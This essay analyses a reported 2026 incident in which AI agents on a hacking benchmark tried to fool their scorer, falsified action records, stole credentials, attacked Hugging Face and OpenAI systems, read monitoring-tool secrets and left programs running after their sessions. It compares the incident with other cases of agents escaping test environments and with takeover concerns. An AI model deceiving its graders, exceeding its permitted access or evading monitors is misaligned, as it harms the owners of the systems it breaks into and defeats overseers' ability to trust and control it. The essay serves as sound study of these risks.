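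Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they concluded that a scorer would check how they got the flag and fail them for cheating. They spent the next few days trying to fool the scorer, although OpenAI's version of the test didn't include this check and would have passed them if they had submitted the flags.

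This gives some empirical support to Bostrom's worry about a machine that never stops checking its 32 paperclips. Jemal Young had said the worry lacked such support. But the agents doubted their success much more than Bostrom's machine does. They thought they would probably fail, which gave them a good reason to keep working.

One agent, known to the others as 49903, dropped a planned test after much the same calculation that stops a clip maker from checking again. It had meant to test a new way of cheating just before submitting its answer, but it estimated that the new method would help in less than 5 per cent of cases, while the test might have more than a 20 per cent chance of ruining its submission.

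### What the agents gathered

The agents mainly collected information about how the scorer worked, what other agents had tried, and whether anyone had found a flaw in the test. They also gathered login credentials and took over a cloud computer that someone else was renting, which gave them better internet access and a place to run programs. They built shared tools for exchanging files and tracking when their own machines would reset.

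Most of these count as resources under the convergence thesis because they were useful for many different tasks. The agents had to break into different programs, but a faster connection helped all of them, so agents with different tasks worked on the same projects. While it was active, one coordinating agent sent roughly a tenth of all the work assignments on the board, and many of the agents that received them passed parts of the work to others.

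The attack on Hugging Face began as a small part of this research. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials, and early the next day it found a way to read files it wasn't authorized to read. Hundreds of agents then stopped their other work and joined the attack. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that they ran code on 41 of the company's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, much of it within 13 hours.

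Even so, the agents spent less time gathering general-purpose resources than trying to deceive the scorer. Wijk and colleagues believe that most activity on the board between the evening of 9 July and the start of the attack went into three projects to deceive it. One aimed to swap the impossible target programs for easier ones, another to falsify records of the agents' actions, and the third to interfere with the scoring itself.

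### What they wanted it for

The agents already had a way to produce the flags, and Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to understand the scorer. Early reports had presented it as a search for the answers to the agents' tasks. In July, for example, Fortune (2026) described the agents as looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets.

They had an AI model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruits and tag each agent with every motive it found.

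| Motive in the agent's recorded reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Getting shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Following another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

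The model also chose a main motive for each agent. The motive was the scorer for about 60 agents and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30. Only about ten had any other main motive, including general infrastructure.

Cotra puts more weight on the general motives. In a Dwarkesh Podcast interview, *Ajeya Cotra*, she said that the agents did many things for "broad, opportunistic, instrumental convergence-type reasons" rather than because they knew how those things would help them cheat. Her main example is their effort to get better internet access, which they often described in their reasoning as a general capability that might help the group. In her post *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she adds that agents often tried to improve the abilities of the whole "swarm" when this didn't particularly benefit their own tasks.

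Her reading and the finding about the scorer are compatible. If 97 agents out of 100 were interested in the scorer and 66 in infrastructure or credentials, at least 63 were interested in both. The convergence thesis predicts that agents will seek general-purpose resources for particular reasons, as someone might build a road to reach a mine. Agents that joined without any clear idea of what they would gain are harder cases. One of the attack's main coordinators hoped to find old logs that might contain something new, even if every earlier attempt had failed.

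A commenter on Cotra's post suggested a simpler description, that the system was just trying very hard to complete its task and found communicating and hiding information useful for that. This is less dramatic than "rogue agency", but it is still instrumental convergence, like the example of Omohundro's chess robot, which robs banks for the same kind of reason.

All these numbers call for some caution. GPT-5.6 Sol tagged the motives, although copies of it made up about 5 per cent of the attackers, and the investigators didn't have time to check its tags closely. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. About 7 per cent of the transcripts also contain false entries that agents made while testing ways to fool the scorer, though the ones the investigators found were small and obvious. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the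 published version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, and a reader of the LessWrong copy called the terms of access extremely restrictive. Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it.

### Rewards for finishing tasks

The agents may have gathered resources because training had rewarded them for it. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI found evidence that training may have accidentally reinforced some of the behaviour behind the incident. During one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) had already thought that the training run in May, the first event in OpenAI's timeline, was probably the key to what went wrong.

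An agent with a rewarded habit of seeking access should seek it even when it is useless, like the key-collecting agent that Thorstad cites, while an agent following a plan should stop seeking a resource once it turns out not to help.

The transcripts contain examples of both habit and planning. Some agents joined the attack almost as soon as they saw it, with little thought about whether it would help them. But the coordinating agent sent others into Hugging Face to find out whether the target programs were stored there, and it seems to have lost interest when they found no connection, though its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of budget. 49903's decision to skip a risky test also looks more like planning than habit.

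Cotra thinks both contributed. Training could have rewarded agents for using message boards or escaping from their test environments, but it can't have rewarded this plan, because no agent had ever carried it out. She compares the agents to people, who have instincts from evolution but also a general ability to plan, which they can use to become senators.

Some agents gave up their own chances of success to help others, and a reward for finishing one's own task explains this less well. Some experiments could permanently break an agent's target program or end its run, so coordinators looked for volunteers, preferably ones with little budget left. One agent with a large budget left hesitated, then agreed after deciding that its own chance of success was probably close to zero anyway.

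The volunteers were willing to trade their own survival for information that other agents could use, which conflicts with the usual list of convergent goals, where self-preservation is near the top. Most had seen a flag that they thought would disqualify them, so they believed they had little to lose. But helping others didn't help them finish their own tasks either. OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate in some settings, which may explain their behavior better than any general argument about rational agents. An agent that cares about the group's success can still gather resources for the group.

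### Imitation and copies of one model

Language models first learn from human writing, which includes a great deal about hackers, secret societies and heroic sacrifice. Cotra thinks the agents picked up ideas such as "the collective" at this stage of training. Some of their behaviour might also come from it. A model asked to continue a story about hackers discovering a hidden message board would probably write something like these transcripts.

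Imitation alone doesn't explain how well the agents' methods worked. They tested ideas, dropped some that failed and built on others over several days. They might have learned to look for passwords from text about hackers, but they still had to find passwords that worked.

The agents also imitated one another. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 per cent soon joined the attack. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was outside its task, but continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it."

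About 95 per cent of the attackers were copies of one research model, all with the same kind of task. Although their target programs differed, they probably had much the same motives. The incident is therefore weaker evidence of convergence than the number of agents suggests. It may mostly show how that model behaves, rather than how agents with different goals behave.

### A faulty test

Many of the tasks were impossible, the agents were wrong about how the scorer worked, and some had enough budget to run for days. Wijk and colleagues think the impossible tasks led agents to search widely for ways to cheat, and that this search led them to the message board. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also acknowledges that the models were running with reduced safeguards.

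Nobody has tested how much difference these faults made. Running the same agents again on tasks they could finish would test this, but OpenAI has deactivated the model that did most of the work. Most of the agents on the board had impossible tasks, though a few had tasks they could do. The great majority of agents OpenAI launched never found the board, so we can't tell what share of them would have joined.

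The faults explain why the agents needed another way to succeed, but not why they took resources instead of giving up or reporting the problem. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting people, and none of them alerted anyone.

Other values can limit what an agent takes, as they do for the people in Thorstad's bank example, but they rarely restrained these agents. One agent decided not to take part because the attack was malicious. Another found that it could delete or restart Hugging Face's machines and chose not to, though it carried on with the rest of the attack. When an agent proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to a dataset, another vetoed the message as manipulative but didn't object to the stolen credentials the agents were using at the time.

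### Did they stop?

An agent's run ended when it submitted an answer, so the incident can't show whether an agent with a limited goal would stop gathering resources after finishing its task. The closest evidence comes from agents that were about to submit. One of them, agent 49903, chose to take fewer risks and finish.

Most of the others didn't stop by choice. Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment, probably because they were shut down from outside. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. One agent whose access had failed decided to wait until the service recovered. Another reported on the board that a stolen credential no longer worked.

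Some agents handed over their notes when their budgets ran low, and some left programs that would send information about the scorer to the board after their runs had ended. Unlike most resources, information can be used, stored and given to others at the same time.

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Cotra interpreted OpenAI's account to mean that later agents, based on a different model, found the old messages, built on them and completed the project to replace the target programs. Platformer quotes OpenAI as saying that agents gained full administrator access to a cluster of the company's research computers between 13 and 19 July. According to The Next Web, the agents read 956 secrets stored inside OpenAI, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had earlier raised an alert about them.

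Cotra says OpenAI seems to have shut these agents down quite soon after they gained that access. The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, thinks it is possible but unlikely that they copied themselves elsewhere first. Nobody has published evidence that they did. Successive groups of agents kept gathering resources, but each had its own tasks, so this doesn't show that any agent was seeking unlimited resources.

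### Other agents and other tasks

A test of convergence needs agents with more varied goals. Cotra mentions a case, also described by OpenAI, in which an agent lacked a tool it needed for a biology task. It too broke out of its test environment and cheated. She concludes that whether a task is impossible matters more than whether it involves hacking. This suggests that the behaviour isn't limited to hacking tasks, although the same company trained the agents in both cases.

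When OpenAI released its o1 model in 2024, it described an earlier case that also began with a broken test. A fault had kept a hacking exercise from starting, and o1 gained access to the system that hosted the exercise and used it to get the answer. OpenAI connected this with instrumental convergence because o1 had gathered more access when its goal proved impossible. The episode was tiny compared with July 2026. It involved only one agent, and the extra access had an immediate use.

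In another case that Cotra describes, a model that METR was testing accidentally crashed part of the service that supplied its tasks. The model then spent a few hours trying to break into METR's systems to restart that part. Here too, the agent sought access to get past an obstacle to its task.

According to a summary of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), at least 16 per cent of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more involved cheating, such as searching for hidden tests. An agent that finds the answers in a neighbouring folder breaks the rules but gains nothing it could use for another goal, so a high rate of cheating is not evidence of an equally high rate of resource gathering.

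ROME, an agent built by researchers affiliated with Alibaba, reportedly diverted computing power to mining cryptocurrency during training. This seems closer to Omohundro's original prediction, because money is about as general a resource as a computer program could acquire. *Let It Flow* (2025), the paper that presents ROME, describes a model trained partly by reinforcement learning for work such as planning trips and operating software.

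But it is hard to see how ROME could have used the money for any of those tasks. Another plausible explanation is imitation. Human attackers who break into cloud computers often install mining software, and plenty of text describes how they do it, so ROME may have reproduced a familiar sequence of commands without having any use for the coins. Evidence that it tried to spend them on more computing power would make the instrumental explanation much stronger.

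Written tests can cover more goals than incidents do, but they show less about behaviour. *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) introduced a benchmark for instrumental goals in language models and reported cases in which a model told to make money tried to copy itself. This fits the thesis, since copies could earn more. But the model was responding to a scenario, and stories about AI systems that escape and multiply are common in training text, so it may have been imitating them. A more convincing test would give the same model many unrelated tasks, including some it could finish easily, and measure whether it took more computing power than each one needed.

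### How far this is from a planet

None of these agents gathered resources on anything like a planetary scale. They took credentials, data and the use of some computers that people had already built and were powering. They had no way to mine ore or make a computer chip. The convergence thesis in its strongest form is about whole galaxies, and even if the July agents had taken every computer at Hugging Face, they would have had a negligible part of the Earth's matter.

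Cotra writes that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She has in mind a different danger, in which agents secretly keep running inside an AI company, bring newer models over to their side and gradually gain control of its work. Readers of her post asked how such agents would get from there to controlling governments. Her argument extrapolates from a single jump in how ambitious and cooperative agents have become, so it is a reason for concern but doesn't establish a trend.

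Control over an AI company would give agents far more computing power than they took in July. They could seek that control without wanting unlimited matter, and they might stop once they had enough computing power to fool a scorer. To show that they would keep going, someone would have to observe agents that kept taking more after they had finished their tasks and had no doubt left about the result.
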